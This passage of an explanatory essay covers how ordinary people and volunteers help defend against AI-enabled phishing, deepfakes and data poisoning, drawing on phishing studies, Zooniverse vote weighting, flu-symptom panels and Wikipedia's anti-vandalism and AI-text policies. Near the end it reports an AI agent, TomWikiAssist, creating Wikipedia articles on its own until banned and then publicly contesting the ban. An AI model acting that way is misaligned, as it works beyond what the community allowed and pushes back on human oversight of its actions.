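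*Engineered Persuasion* (2026) collected 1,436 ratings of AI-written spear phishing messages at four levels of personalisation. People said they would open the link in 36.9% of cases, and the odds rose by about 28% with each level. What people say in a study may differ from what they click at work, so the trend is more informative than the percentage. The most personalised messages also seemed only modestly more convincing than the least personalised, by under 8 points out of 100.

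*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) generated emails from people's public social media posts and compared them with real phishing emails. Participants who saw the AI-written emails found them well made and not very suspicious, although they knew about as much about phishing as the group that saw the real ones. More personal emails aroused less suspicion. This is bad for crowd reporting as well as for the recipient, because people rarely report emails they don't find suspicious.

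### Faces, voices and video

A criminal can also clone a relative's voice or appear on a video call as the head of finance. People are poor at recognising these synthetic imitations, called deepfakes. *Human Performance in Detecting Deepfakes* (Diel et al., 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found an average accuracy of 55.5%, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy was 53% for images, 57% for video and 62% for audio, but the uncertainty was wide enough that none of these figures differed reliably from guessing.

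Cloned voices have since become a particular worry, because scammers can use them to pose as a relative on the phone. In *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid played people short recordings. Listeners thought a cloned voice and the original were the same person about 80% of the time, and recognised a clone as artificial only about 60% of the time.

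Training helps more with deepfakes than with phishing, though people start out very poor at spotting them. *Training Human Super-Recognizers' Detection and Discrimination of AI-Generated Faces* (Gray et al., 2025) tested about five minutes of training on common flaws in synthetic faces. Before training, ordinary participants took most of the AI-made faces for real and identified only 31%, which is worse than guessing. Afterwards they identified 51%. Super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at remembering faces, improved from 41% to 64%. In the pooled studies, aids such as training and AI support raised average accuracy to about 65%.

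These gains may not last. Learning to spot misshapen teeth or blurred hair helps only until newer generators draw them properly, and the systems available to criminals in late 2026 are better than those used in most of these experiments. Participants also knew that some of what they saw was fake, while someone who answers a frightened call from a familiar voice has had no such warning.

### Spotting AI and spotting an attack

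Recognising that something is AI-made is a different ability from recognising that it is an attack, and only the second protects people's money. Ordinary people who are poor at the first may still be useful detectors. A clinic may use a language model to write genuine payment reminders, and a person can type a scam by hand. The most common scam in the 7726 reports was the "wrong number" text, in which a stranger starts a conversation by pretending to have misdialled. It works whether a person or an AI wrote it.

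Even a perfect AI detector would therefore be a weak scam detector. Suppose AI writes half of genuine messages and 90% of scams, and one message in 10,000 is a scam. Knowing that a message is AI-written raises the chance that it is a scam from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.8 in 10,000. As more honest businesses use AI to write, AI authorship becomes an even weaker sign of a scam.

The useful evidence often lies outside the message. The clinic patient who remembered paying in March could question the reminder without knowing who wrote it. Someone who gets an urgent call that seems to be from a relative can hang up and ring the number they already have. Report Fraud recommends similar checks, such as contacting an organisation through a number from an old bill or dialling 159 to reach a bank. On the same page, it also suggests looking for spelling mistakes. That advice is dated, as Report Fraud partly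 acknowledges, but calling back works equally well however convincing the fake is.

This check isn't foolproof. A patient who typed the clinic's real address would still have reached the fake payment form. Calling back every time also annoys many genuine callers, so most people do it only when a request already seems strange or expensive.

### Why one recipient can protect a hundred

If a crowd receives the same message, most of its members can fall for it and the crowd can still catch it. Suppose that each of *n* recipients reports with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them reports is

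1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

In the fifteen-month experiment, *q* was about 9.4%. The last column below uses an invented figure of 2% to show what would happen if better-written messages aroused much less suspicion.

| People who receive the message | Chance of a report if 9.4% report | Chance of a report if 2% report |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | over 99.9% | 87% |
| 10 | 63% | 18% |
| 1 | 9% | 2% |

With a hundred recipients, the defence still usually works even if reporting is almost five times rarer. The formula does not include the click rate. Even if 54 of the 100 would click, one early report that passes triage lets the company delete the message from every inbox where it is still unread. This does not protect people who click in the first few minutes, so the speed of the reports matters as much as their number.

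People who have already fallen for a message can still protect their colleagues by reporting it quickly. Among participants in the experiment who had done something dangerous and received no training page, 6% reported the email immediately afterwards.

The problem is the bottom row, where each message goes to one person, and AI makes it affordable to target every victim this way. Only the target can report such a message, so nobody reports it if she is fooled. Even if she recognises the scam and reports it, blocking that exact message protects no one else, because nobody else was going to receive it. Automatic grouping also stops working because there are no near-copies to group, so an analyst has to judge a single odd email without knowing that forty other people found it odd.

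None of the experiments described here measured how well people report such messages. The eight emails in the fifteen-month study all imitated broad campaigns. The company had also planned one imitating CEO fraud, in which a criminal poses as the boss, but cancelled it because it caused so much confusion.

Even when attackers personalise the wording, they still tend to reuse a website, phone number, sending account or bank account across victims, because new ones take effort to set up. In the attack on the clinic, for example, all the links led to the same altered page, so one patient's phone call could protect the rest. Reporting systems should therefore work better against AI if they match these shared parts instead of text. Such matching will still fail against an attacker who uses a new account for each victim, or who only needs the victim to say a password aloud.

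### Blaming the person who clicked

A serious objection to giving users any of this work is that people asked to detect scams will be blamed when they miss one. Citron and Eichensehr raised a version of this objection about employees whose bosses never trained them. The experiments suggest that it applies to trained employees too. UC San Diego Health tells its staff to "Be a Human Firewall", and more than half of them clicked on a phishing link within eight months. If most people fail a standard within a year, the system is badly designed, and punishing individuals for failing would be unfair even if it worked.

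Punishing employees for clicking on phishing links probably wouldn't work. Employees who expect trouble have a good reason to keep quiet, so the company loses reports from people who realise their mistake a moment later. Those reports are especially valuable because the company can use them to identify accounts the attacker may already control.

The best reply to the objection is that reporting is much less demanding than resisting. A firm that depends on reports needs only a few employees to be right, fairly soon, while one that depends on nobody clicking needs every employee to be right every time. The firm that depends on reports can tolerate mistakes by the others, and it need not blame anyone if it also does the work that individuals cannot do, such as filtering, triage and getting sites removed.

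Some of that work spares users the decision. A standard called DMARC lets the owner of an email domain tell other mail systems to reject messages that falsely claim to come from it. NCSC found that criminals sent about 83 million emails in the name of British ministerial departments in one 30-day period, and that DMARC blocked 99.6% of them. In the health sector it blocked only 25% of forged emails, because many organisations had not turned on the strict setting. As a result, their patients had to judge hundreds of thousands of forged emails that the setting could have stopped.

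The reply is weakest for tailored attacks, where there are no other recipients to report the scam and the victim is the last line of defence. If a caller sounds exactly like her son, neither reporting nor advice to listen more carefully can protect her. She needs safeguards that work even when she believes the caller, such as a bank that delays an unusual transfer or an employer that requires a second person to approve it.

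## Citizen science and volunteer disease reporting

When many people report on the same thing, somebody has to decide whose judgement to trust. Scientists who work on citizen science projects, in which volunteers from the public collect or analyse research data, have studied this problem for almost twenty years. Galaxy Zoo, which began in 2007, asks volunteers to sort pictures of galaxies by shape. It now runs on Zooniverse, a platform for many such projects. In July 2026, Zooniverse volunteers passed a billion classifications, each of which is one person's answer about one item (NASA, 2026).

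### From amateur votes to reliable data

The basic method is to show each item to many people and combine their answers. Early results in *Radio Galaxy Zoo EMU* (2025) suggest that, with enough independent classifications, volunteers are together almost as accurate as a consensus of experts. But a plain vote counts a careless newcomer as much as a skilled regular, so Space Warps, another Zooniverse project, weights volunteers' answers by their record.

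Volunteers on the Space Warps project look for gravitational lenses, which are massive galaxies whose gravity bends the light of a more distant galaxy into arcs or multiple images. Like attacks, lenses are rare. *Space Warps* (Marshall, Verma and colleagues, 2015) describes a first search in which the team expected a lens in about one image in 5,000. Around 37,000 volunteers made 11 million classifications of 430,000 images over eight months.

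The organisers mixed in test images with known answers. Some were real photographs with a simulated lens added, and others were ones that experts had found to contain no lens. Tests made up two in five of a newcomer's images at first, eventually falling to one in ten. Volunteers learned whether they were right only after answering, and the software recorded each volunteer's accuracy on both kinds of test.

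The software uses Bayes' rule to turn this record into a weight. Suppose Ana recognises 90% of lenses and wrongly reports one in 5% of empty images, while Ben recognises 60% and wrongly reports one in 40%. Before anyone looks, the probability that an image contains a lens is 0.0002. If Ana reports one, the probability becomes

0.9 × 0.0002 ÷ (0.9 × 0.0002 + 0.05 × 0.9998) = 0.0036

This is the starting point for Ben's vote. If he also reports a lens, the probability becomes

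0.6 × 0.0036 ÷ (0.6 × 0.0036 + 0.4 × 0.9964) = 0.0054

If Ben sees no lens, the probability that the image contains one falls to 0.0024. When Ana reports a lens, the odds are multiplied by 18, compared with only 1.5 when Ben does. Space Warps counted an image as a detection at a probability of 95%, which would take four volunteers like Ana or 29 like Ben, all reporting a lens. Reports from someone who guesses at random don't change the probability.

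With these weights, volunteers found about 90% of the simulated lenses and raised few false alarms. When Marshall and colleagues gave every vote the same weight, volunteers never found as many as 80% in the first round or 60% in a harder second round. The simulated lenses they had chosen were fairly easy to see, so volunteers probably missed a larger share of the real ones. *A transient search using combined human and machine classifications* (2017) also found that this weighting considerably improved on plain human scores.

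A more recent version of the system estimates skill as

skill = (1 + correct answers) ÷ (2 + tests seen)

Space Warps estimates each volunteer's accuracy separately for lenses and empty images. Newcomers start at 0.5 on both, so their first votes carry no weight. A volunteer who has correctly identified all nine test lenses they were shown scores 0.91 on lenses. *Refining the strong lens sample with Space Warps crowd-sourced science* (2026) points out that the estimate is unreliable when a volunteer has seen few tests, especially if they have to choose among four grades instead of answering yes or no.

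The votes weren't fully independent, because volunteers could read a discussion forum before answering. Marshall and colleagues attributed around 60% of the missed test lenses they examined to random variation in the votes of inexperienced volunteers. They suggested sending doubtful images to more skilled people, which a team checking scam reports could also do.

### A few people do most of the work

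Sauermann and Franzoni's *Crowd science user contribution patterns and their implications* followed seven Zooniverse projects for 180 days after their launch in 2010. The projects attracted 100,386 participants, who gave 129,540 hours of work. On average, the busiest tenth of participants made 79% of the classifications, and only 27% came back after their first day. Those who came back made 85% of the classifications.

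Sauermann and Franzoni valued the labour at about $1.5 million. They got nearly the same total whether they used a student research assistant's wage of $12 an hour or the rates paid for similar tasks on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

*Quantifying online citizen science* (Strasser, Tancoigne and colleagues, 2023) found that this pattern still held on Galaxy Zoo in November 2019, when the busiest tenth of volunteers did 79% of the work. Of the about 2.3 million people who had ever contributed to Zooniverse, only 20,748, or 0.9%, were active in June 2021. Work on Space Warps was even more concentrated. In its first round, 375 people, or 1% of the volunteers, made 90% of the contribution, taking into account both skill and the number of images.

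A science project that loses its most active volunteers can finish later, but a defence that has to run every day may fall behind. Suppose 100 volunteers check scam reports and ten of them do 79% of the work, each doing about as much as 34 of the others. If two of those ten leave, the team loses about 16% of its capacity. If its workload had been 90% of its original capacity, it would now be 107% of the remaining capacity, and the backlog would grow until the team found at least 25 ordinary volunteers or one as active as those who left.

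Volunteers also contribute at irregular times. In the seven projects, their hours peaked soon after launch and then declined, with spikes after publicity such as an article in *Time*. Even people who were active on at least seven days waited an average of five days before their second visit and eight days between their sixth and seventh. Sauermann and Franzoni concluded that crowds are probably better suited to working through an archive than to monitoring live data continuously. Live projects can still work, and *Kilonova Seekers* (2024) describes one in which volunteers check new telescope images for brief cosmic events, though activity there also rose clearly after a newsletter.

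There are some reasons for optimism. Skill in Space Warps was spread much more widely than effort, so many capable people could have done more. Retention was far higher on eBird, where people record the birds they see: 49% of everyone who had ever contributed was active in June 2021. June is a busy month for nature projects, but the comparable figure for iNaturalist was only 8%. Still, many eBird users would probably have gone birdwatching anyway. Defence may likewise keep more volunteers if reporting takes a few seconds during something they already do, such as reading email.

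Volunteer projects also need funding. Zooniverse (2025) relies on American federal grants and warned that its work was in jeopardy when the government proposed halving the budgets of NASA and the National Science Foundation.

### Sharing the work with classifiers

Software now often decides which items volunteers see. About a third of Zooniverse projects used machine learning or other AI by June 2025, according to Zooniverse's *Ethical Considerations for Machine Learning in Public-Engaged Research* (2025). The largest gravitational lens search so far used images from the Euclid space telescope. Neural networks sorted 68 million objects, volunteers looked at 300,000 of them and researchers graded 30,000, according to Holloway, Verma and colleagues' *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) B* (2026). The search found 15,072 definite or probable lenses.

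Volunteers made 4.5 million classifications for this search, less than half as many as in the first Space Warps search. The project required at least six classifications before it discarded an image, so showing volunteers all 68 million objects would have taken more than 400 million classifications, or over three years at 10 million a month. Zooniverse's *10 million classifications for citizen science month* (2026) reports that volunteers across the whole platform reached that pace in March and April 2026, but had done so only a handful of times before.

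Each week, the Galaxy Zoo team retrains its classifier on all the volunteers' answers so far, and the classifier removes galaxies whose shape it can already predict with confidence. In a project described in *Galaxy Zoo* (2025), it removed 77.8% of galaxies early, including 528 that no volunteer saw. Initial tests had suggested this would make the work about five times faster.

Volunteers' answers can also train a model that then does most of the labelling, so one answer improves the labels of many items. For *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1): First visual morphology catalogue* (2025), volunteers gave five answers per galaxy for most of 114,000 galaxies, and a model trained on those answers labelled galaxies in the survey's first quick data release.

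Volunteers also save experts time. In *Discovering Strong Gravitational Lenses in the Dark Energy Survey* (2025), they cut 22,564 images chosen by software to 2,502 for experts to inspect. In the Euclid search, however, researchers had time to grade only the images that volunteers scored highest, so they missed thousands of likely lenses. The search found an estimated 73% of definite lenses, but only 34% of definite and probable ones together. Recruiting more volunteers would not have fixed this without more expert time or a better way to choose which images the experts saw.

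A classifier can also reject something important, so that nobody sees it. To check for this, Holloway and colleagues showed volunteers 50,000 randomly chosen objects, regardless of their classifier scores. The volunteers' votes identified only one probable lens that the classifiers had rejected. An earlier Euclid search, described in *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1). The Strong Lensing Discovery Engine C* (2025), found 2 of its 250 definite lenses among random images that no classifier had chosen. These results are encouraging, but random samples contain so few lenses that they give only a rough estimate of how many the classifiers miss.

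The effect of classifiers on volunteers' motivation is less clear. Removing dull images could make the work more interesting, but it also leaves people with harder decisions. *Grand Challenges for the Convergence of Computational and Citizen Science Research* (2026) warns that automation may put volunteers off and that productivity tools may give them fewer chances to learn. In *Entangled responsibility* (2025), a retired volunteer describes an app that suggested labels for her sound recordings. She didn't recognise many of the suggested sounds and switched to describing her recordings by hand.

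Zooniverse volunteers had varied reactions to AI, and the platform spent a year discussing it with them and with outside experts. *A New AI Ethics Framework for Zooniverse* (Burgess and Blickhan, 2026) announced the resulting recommendations for project teams. The busy months of 2026 suggest that AI has not driven volunteers away in large numbers, though classification counts don't show who left or who would have joined. Clear communication may also reduce how much volunteers contribute. In a randomised experiment on Zooniverse, *Trade-offs in motivating volunteer effort* found that people who received more information about the task contributed less but did better work.

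### Weekly reports of illness

In participatory disease surveillance, volunteers report their own symptoms to programmes such as Influenzanet in Europe, FluTracking in Australia and Outbreaks Near Me (formerly Flu Near You) in the United States. Health agencies can then detect illness in people who don't see a doctor.

Britain's version, FluSurvey, uses the same format as those in other European countries. Each week an email reminds participants to tick any symptoms they have had since their last report. A healthy person can finish in under half a minute. People with symptoms answer further questions about when they fell ill, whether they sought care or took a test, and whether they missed work. The system counts an illness as flu-like if it began suddenly and included at least one general symptom, such as fever or headache, and one respiratory symptom, such as a cough.

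Green, Mellor and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring influenza-like symptoms in the UK through participatory surveillance*, studied 3,057 participants over the winters of 2023–24 and 2024–25. Only 14% of flu-like illnesses led to any contact with health services, so the survey recorded many cases that clinical data would miss. They then compared weekly rates in England with three official measures for the second winter:

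| Official measure | Strongest correlation | Timing of FluSurvey |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to family doctors | 0.73 | One week earlier |
| Hospital admissions for flu | 0.88 | Same week |
| Share of laboratory flu tests that were positive | 0.88 | One week later |

The survey therefore tracked the flu season well but gave little early warning. Even its lead over family doctors is doubtful, because visits to doctors dipped around Christmas, when flu was peaking. The comparison also covers only one 20-week season, with a lot of flu and comparatively little Covid. In a winter with several viruses circulating, flu-like symptoms would be a poorer guide to flu.

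Participation in FluSurvey was steady across two winters after the pandemic. It had 2,540 participants in the first winter and 2,273 in the second, when the season was shorter, and 1,757 people took part in both. The typical participant answered in 72% of weeks in the first winter and 75% in the second. Participation was much steadier than on Zooniverse, probably because the survey is short and comes with a weekly reminder. But FluSurvey relaunched in 2023 and asked earlier participants to register again, so these figures describe the people who stayed and don't measure how many left after the pandemic.

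Testing fell more sharply. Participants took a Covid test in 48% of flu-like illnesses in the first winter, but a test of any kind in only 23% in the second. They were also unrepresentative, with an average age of about 60 and hardly any children.

### Detecting a deliberate outbreak

A panel of this size would be very unlikely to notice a deliberate outbreak first. FluSurvey received about 1,500 reports a week, or one for every 46,000 people in Britain. If an attacker infected 10,000 people in one city, the chance that the panel included even one of them would be only about one in five, and that person's fever would look the same as any other reported fever.

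A national outbreak would have to be very large to show up in the panel's reports. Suppose 3% of participants, or 45 people, report a flu-like illness in an ordinary week. Chance alone would often move this number up or down by about seven, so an increase of 13 would only just be noticeable. If the panel represented the country perfectly, that increase would correspond to about 600,000 more sick people. A doctor or laboratory that identified a single unusual infection could raise the alarm far sooner.

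People who notice something strange may also do better than a fixed questionnaire. *Epidemiological methods in transition* recounts how local news media in Mexico reported the first cases of the 2009 flu pandemic before American or international health agencies detected them. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from people's searches, missed the start of that pandemic and overestimated cases by 140% in the 2012–13 season.

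The panel would be more useful after somebody else had raised the alarm. Health agencies could add questions about the new disease and estimate how many people were ill at home, even if clinics were too busy to keep good records. Participants could also take their own samples so that a laboratory could identify the disease, which cannot be done from a list of symptoms. *Innovations in public health surveillance* says that samples people take themselves have already allowed rapid assessment of flu in communities.

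### What changes when someone tries to poison the data

Volunteers in citizen science work under easier conditions than volunteers defending against AI misuse. Taking five months to classify a galaxy does no harm, but a phishing site may do most of its damage in a few hours. Astronomers can test volunteers convincingly by adding a simulated gravitational lens to a photograph, and can often settle doubtful cases with better observations. A company can plant simulated scams too, but its tests will go out of date as criminals change their methods. Human volunteers have some advantage here because they can recognise things they were not trained on. Marshall and colleagues mention volunteers who found a red arc after training mainly on blue and green ones.

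The biggest difference between classifying galaxies and reporting AI misuse is that attackers try to deceive the volunteers. Marshall and colleagues considered a volunteer who deliberately gives the wrong answer every time, and who would be as useful as a perfect one because the software would learn to reverse their answers. A competent saboteur would answer every test honestly and lie only about their own attack.

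Suppose four honest volunteers with Ana's record flag a malicious message in a system that works like Space Warps. As in the lens example, the system would give a 95% probability that the message is malicious. Two saboteurs with equally good records could reduce that to 19% by calling the message harmless. Skill weighting therefore protects well against incompetent volunteers but poorly against someone who has earned trust in order to abuse it, as an attacker did in the open-source project XZ Utils.

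Some of the methods would still help against an attacker. If newcomers' votes carry no weight, an attacker cannot swing a decision by opening a thousand accounts overnight. Hidden tests make the attacker do honest work first, although AI could reduce that effort by answering the tests for every account. Limiting the weight of any one person's vote would reduce the damage from a trusted saboteur, but it would also lose some accuracy when everyone is honest. The limit would help with honest mistakes too. In one Space Warps case, a single error by a very skilled volunteer turned an empty image into a detection.

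Random checks remain useful because an attacker cannot choose which items they cover. A team that rechecks 1% of messages at random has only a 1% chance of catching any particular one, so these checks work best against broad failures, such as a classifier that misses a whole type of scam.

Disease panels are much easier to poison, since anyone can register and nobody examines the people who report symptoms. In the example with 45 flu-like illnesses a week, an attacker with 45 fake participants could double the apparent number of cases. Green and colleagues tried leaving out each participant's first report, because people may join when already ill, but this would delay fake participants by only a week. Hospital admissions and laboratory results are harder to fake, so if illness rises sharply only in the questionnaire, the health agency should check who has recently joined before it warns the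 public.

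## Wikipedia's patrol against vandalism and AI-written text

Almost anyone can change a Wikipedia article, and the change usually appears at once, so the site's volunteers have always had to deal with vandals. The work stays manageable because Wikipedia stores every earlier version of each page. An editor who sees a bad change can restore the previous version with one click, which is called a revert, without waiting for a specialist.

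### One bad edit, layer by layer

Suppose someone edits the article on a small-town mayor to say, falsely, that she went to prison for fraud. Before Wikipedia saves the change, edit filters check it against rules that experienced editors wrote. A filter can block an edit, warn its author or tag it for attention. Filters are good at catching crude patterns, such as a new account emptying a whole page, but the sentence about the mayor probably doesn't match any of them.

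ClueBot NG examines the edit next. Two editors operate this program, which runs automatically and continually, according to Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG*. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012) reports that in mid-2012 it was undoing more than 40,000 acts of vandalism a month, half of them within five seconds. If a person needed 30 seconds for each, this work would take over 330 hours a month. But the program catches only the most obvious vandalism, and a calm, grammatical lie about a mayor may well get past it.

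Other models score new edits by how likely they are to be damaging, so that patrollers, the volunteers who watch recent changes, can check the most suspicious ones first. An unsourced accusation from a new account should rank fairly high. Many patrollers use programs such as Huggle, which shows the text before and after the edit and lets them approve or reject it with a click. If they miss the edit, it may still appear on the watchlist of someone who follows the mayor's article. If nobody catches it there, a reader has to notice it.

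The Signpost (2009), Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper, described a study in which the median time to correct vandalism was four minutes. Patrollers fixed most blatant cases within seconds, and readers and other editors gradually found the rest. Some corrections take much longer. In 2005, a false claim linking the journalist John Seigenthaler to the Kennedy assassinations stayed up for about four months. The community then tightened its rules, so an editor who finds the sentence about the mayor should now delete it immediately, without discussing it first.

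### Choosing how many good edits to lose

ClueBot NG gives each edit a score and reverts those above a threshold. To set the threshold, its operators decide what share of good edits they are willing to revert by mistake, called the false-positive rate, and test the program on edits that people have already labelled. If they will accept one mistake per 1,000 good edits, and the test set contains 10,000 good edits, they set the threshold so that only ten of those score above it. The program then catches only the vandalism that also scores above the threshold.

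The table compares the program's strict and loose settings on an invented day with 100,000 edits, 5,000 of them vandalism. In this example, the program catches 40% of vandalism on the strict setting and 70% on the loose one.

| Good edits reverted by mistake | Vandalism the program removes | Good edits it removes | Vandalism left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 95 | 3,000 |
| 1% | 3,500 | 950 | 1,500 |

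The loose setting halves the patrollers' work, but it reverts ten times as many honest contributors, and more than a fifth of its reverts are wrong. The operators can choose the strict setting, which misses most vandalism, only because people are available to find the other 3,000 edits.

### Why the vandal usually loses

A vandal has to think of something to write, type it and perhaps open a new account after a block, while a patroller who recognises the vandalism can undo it in a few seconds. Defence therefore takes less effort than attack, which is unusual among the cases of civilian defence. A bank customer who has sent money to a scammer, for example, cannot reverse the transfer with a click.

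Quick reverts also give people who vandalise for attention little reward, because few readers see their edits. If 1,000 people a day read the mayor's article, a false sentence that lasts five seconds will most likely reach nobody. One that lasts four minutes reaches about three people, and one that lasts a day reaches all 1,000.

ClueBot NG stopped working four times in the first half of 2011, for days to weeks at a time. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) used these outages as a natural experiment to test how much the speed of reverts depended on the bot. The overall time to revert damaging edits almost doubled during the outages. A significantly smaller share of the edits made in those periods was reverted at the time, but other editors and tools eventually dealt with the damaging ones.

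The human patrol therefore had some spare capacity in 2011, and losing ClueBot NG caused a delay but no permanent damage. This is reassuring for an outage of a few weeks, but it doesn't show that volunteers could have kept up the extra work for a year, or that they would have cleared the backlog if the program had never returned.

ClueBot NG went offline again on October 20, 2026, after researchers announced serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind much of the web. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia's servers, closed several services to repair the flaws, including Toolforge, which hosts ClueBot NG and many other volunteer-run programs. *Wikipedian governor-elect of Alaska* (Bri, Beta Beta Beta and colleagues, 2026), an issue of The Signpost, reports that edits to Wikipedia fell by about half. The Foundation restored access two days later. The fall covers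 all edits, including routine ones by bots, so it gives little evidence of how long vandalism stayed up. Unlike the 2011 outages, however, the shutdown showed that one fault can remove many automated defences at once. An attacker who expected such a shutdown could time a campaign for it.

### The good newcomers who left

A patroller can remove a newcomer's honest but clumsy sentence with the same click that removes a lie about a mayor. The number of active editors on English Wikipedia (those making at least five edits a month) peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then began to fall. Halfaker and colleagues studied whether the patrol was partly responsible.

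They first had to rule out the possibility that newcomers had simply got worse. With help from Wikipedia volunteers, they judged the first edits of 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011, with the dates hidden. The share who meant well, including those whose edits weren't much use, fell from 92.2% in early 2005 to 79.8% in early 2006 and then stayed fairly steady. The treatment of these well-meaning newcomers changed sharply afterwards:

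| Well-meaning newcomers | First half of 2006 | First half of 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Had an edit reverted in their first session | 6.1% | 18.2% |
| Were still editing at least two months later | 25.6% | 11.7% |

In a separate random sample of 100,000 newcomers of all kinds, those whose edits were reverted in their first session had roughly half the odds of staying of those who weren't reverted. When the revert was made with an automated tool, the odds were about a quarter of those for unreverted newcomers. Among well-meaning newcomers, the extra effect of a tool looked even larger, but the estimate was very imprecise.

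First-session reverts probably explain only a small part of the decline, though. They affected about 12 more newcomers in every hundred in 2007 than in 2006. If a quarter of those newcomers would otherwise have stayed, and all of them left, retention would have fallen by about three percentage points, but it fell by almost 14. Halfaker and colleagues found that newcomers became less likely to stay as the years passed, even after accounting for rejection. Deleted articles, later reverts and a growing body of rules may also have contributed.

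The tools may have done harm mainly by making rejection impersonal. By custom, a Wikipedia newcomer who disagrees with a revert raises it on the article's discussion page, and the editor who reverted them replies. Editors who reverted by hand replied 56% of the time in 2010, and those using Twinkle, a set of extra browser buttons, replied 53% of the time on average. Huggle users replied only 7% of the time. Newcomers also tried 2,250 times to start a discussion after an automated tool had rejected their work, and none of the major bots could answer.

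Fast tools therefore saved patrollers time partly by skipping a conversation that might have produced more patrollers. In the queue model, incoming work falls immediately, but the loss of future reviewers appears years later and doesn't show up in daily statistics.

The low number of administrators has since become a separate problem. Any editor can revert a change, but only administrators, whom the community elects, can delete a page or block an account. In April 2026 English Wikipedia had 411 active administrators, a record low, according to *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias* (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, 2026). A new election process had seemed to stabilise the number for a while.

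Fewer newcomers may also be arriving. In a comment below Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues' *Community Tech development team disbanded* (2026), the experienced editor Kudpung wrote that registrations had dropped but the stream of new articles had not. The report describes how the Foundation disbanded a team of five engineers and a manager who had worked on tools that editors requested. The Foundation said that having a centralised team caused frequent bottlenecks, and it planned to spread the work across several other teams.

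### When checking costs more than writing

AI-written articles weaken the advantage that reverts give defenders. An editor can still remove the text with one click, but checking whether it should be removed can take an afternoon.

Someone using a chatbot might spend two minutes producing an article about a minor nineteenth-century engineer, with 20 references. A careful reviewer has to find each source, read the relevant part and compare it with the sentence it supposedly supports. At six minutes per source, this takes two hours, or 60 times as long as producing the article. Ten volunteers who each give five hours a week could check 25 such articles a week, while one person with a chatbot could produce another 25 in under an hour.

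Invented sources are hard to identify, because a book that can't be found online may still exist, especially if it is old or in another language. A real source that doesn't support the sentence citing it is even harder to catch, because the reviewer has to read it. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that when Wiki Education, which trains new editors, looked for AI text in its participants' work, it mainly checked whether citations were real. ClueBot NG is little help, because fluent, neutral prose with footnotes looks much like a good edit.

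An AI agent can also do this without a person asking for each article. In early March 2026, a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist wrote several articles and edited other pages before editors caught and banned it, according to *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026). The editor Ilyas Lebleu told Adair that such an agent could run "24 hours per day" and do far more damage than a human, even one using a language model.

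Lebleu helped found WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of editors who look for AI-written text. According to 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes*, the founders noticed unnatural prose in articles and produced similar prose with ChatGPT, which gave them a list of catchphrases to search for. The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI generated content* reports that the project had more than 200 registered volunteers and that the German edition had chosen an outright ban.

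### From judging claims to judging signs

Deleting a Wikipedia article normally takes a seven-day discussion. In August 2025, English Wikipedia let administrators skip that discussion for AI-written pages that nobody had reviewed. An editor told 404 Media that the site needed to delete bogus content as quickly as people could generate it (*Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles*).

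The rule accepted two main kinds of evidence. One was text that a chatbot had addressed to its user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on". A leftover phrase like this indicates that the person who posted the page hadn't proofread it, as heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy* explains. The other was sources that didn't exist or had nothing to do with the subject. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* gives the example of beetle research cited in a computer science article.

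Fake references and leftover chatbot phrases both let a reviewer stop early. If three in ten of the engineer's references are fake and one clear fake is enough, a reviewer who checks them in random order will find one after about three checks, which takes 20 minutes instead of two hours. A leftover chatbot phrase takes seconds to spot.

The rules then came to depend even less on judging each claim. A guideline adopted on November 24, 2025, and quoted by Willison (2025), told editors not to use a model to generate new articles from scratch, but left open whether they could use one to expand old articles. On March 20, 2026, the community banned AI-generated article text. Editors may still use a model to copyedit their own writing or to help translate an article from another Wikipedia, according to *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints* (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues,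 2026). More than 40 editors took part in the discussion, and support for the ban was overwhelming.

By mid-2026 the Wikipedia community had gone further with a guideline, *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content*, that lets editors remove a contributor's work without reviewing it once others have established that the person has a history of using AI. Editors can revert the contributor's changes to existing pages and propose deleting any page where the contributor is the only significant author. If nobody objects within five days, an administrator checks that the case meets the requirements and deletes the page.

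The table sets out what a reviewer has to establish under each approach.

| Approach | What the reviewer has to establish |
|---|---|
| Ordinary review | Whether each claim has a source that supports it |
| Speedy deletion, August 2025 | That the page contains a telltale phrase or bogus sources |
| Ban on AI text, March 2026 | That a model wrote the text and neither exception applies |
| Presumptive removal, by mid-2026 | That the contributor used AI and this edit fits the same pattern |

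The newer rules don't require anyone to show that a particular sentence is false. The agent behind TomWikiAssist objected to this in blog posts quoted in 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, writing that its edits had "cited verifiable sources" and that editors had instead questioned whether it was real enough to have chosen its topics. The objection has some merit if the sources did support the text. But somebody would have had to check every source to find out, and the agent could have written more articles in the meantime.

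### What presumption saves and what it loses

The value of presumptive removal depends mostly on how much of the removed work was sound. If a contributor has added 50 articles with 20 references each, full review would take 100 hours. Under the guideline, volunteers might spend two hours establishing that the person used AI and five minutes on each article, or about six hours in total. If ten of the articles were sound, full review would take about ten hours for each one it saved, and a volunteer could probably write a decent short article in that time. If 40 were sound, it would take only two and a half hours for each, and removing them would be much harder to defend.

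The guideline is meant to limit mistakes about who used AI. An editor who removes work this way should link to a discussion that justifies it, and the removed edits must match the timing and pattern of those that were very likely AI-generated. If the contributor is blocked, volunteers must first allow enough time for an appeal, usually about a week. They must also work out when the person began using AI, and edits made before ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, are very unlikely to qualify for removal.

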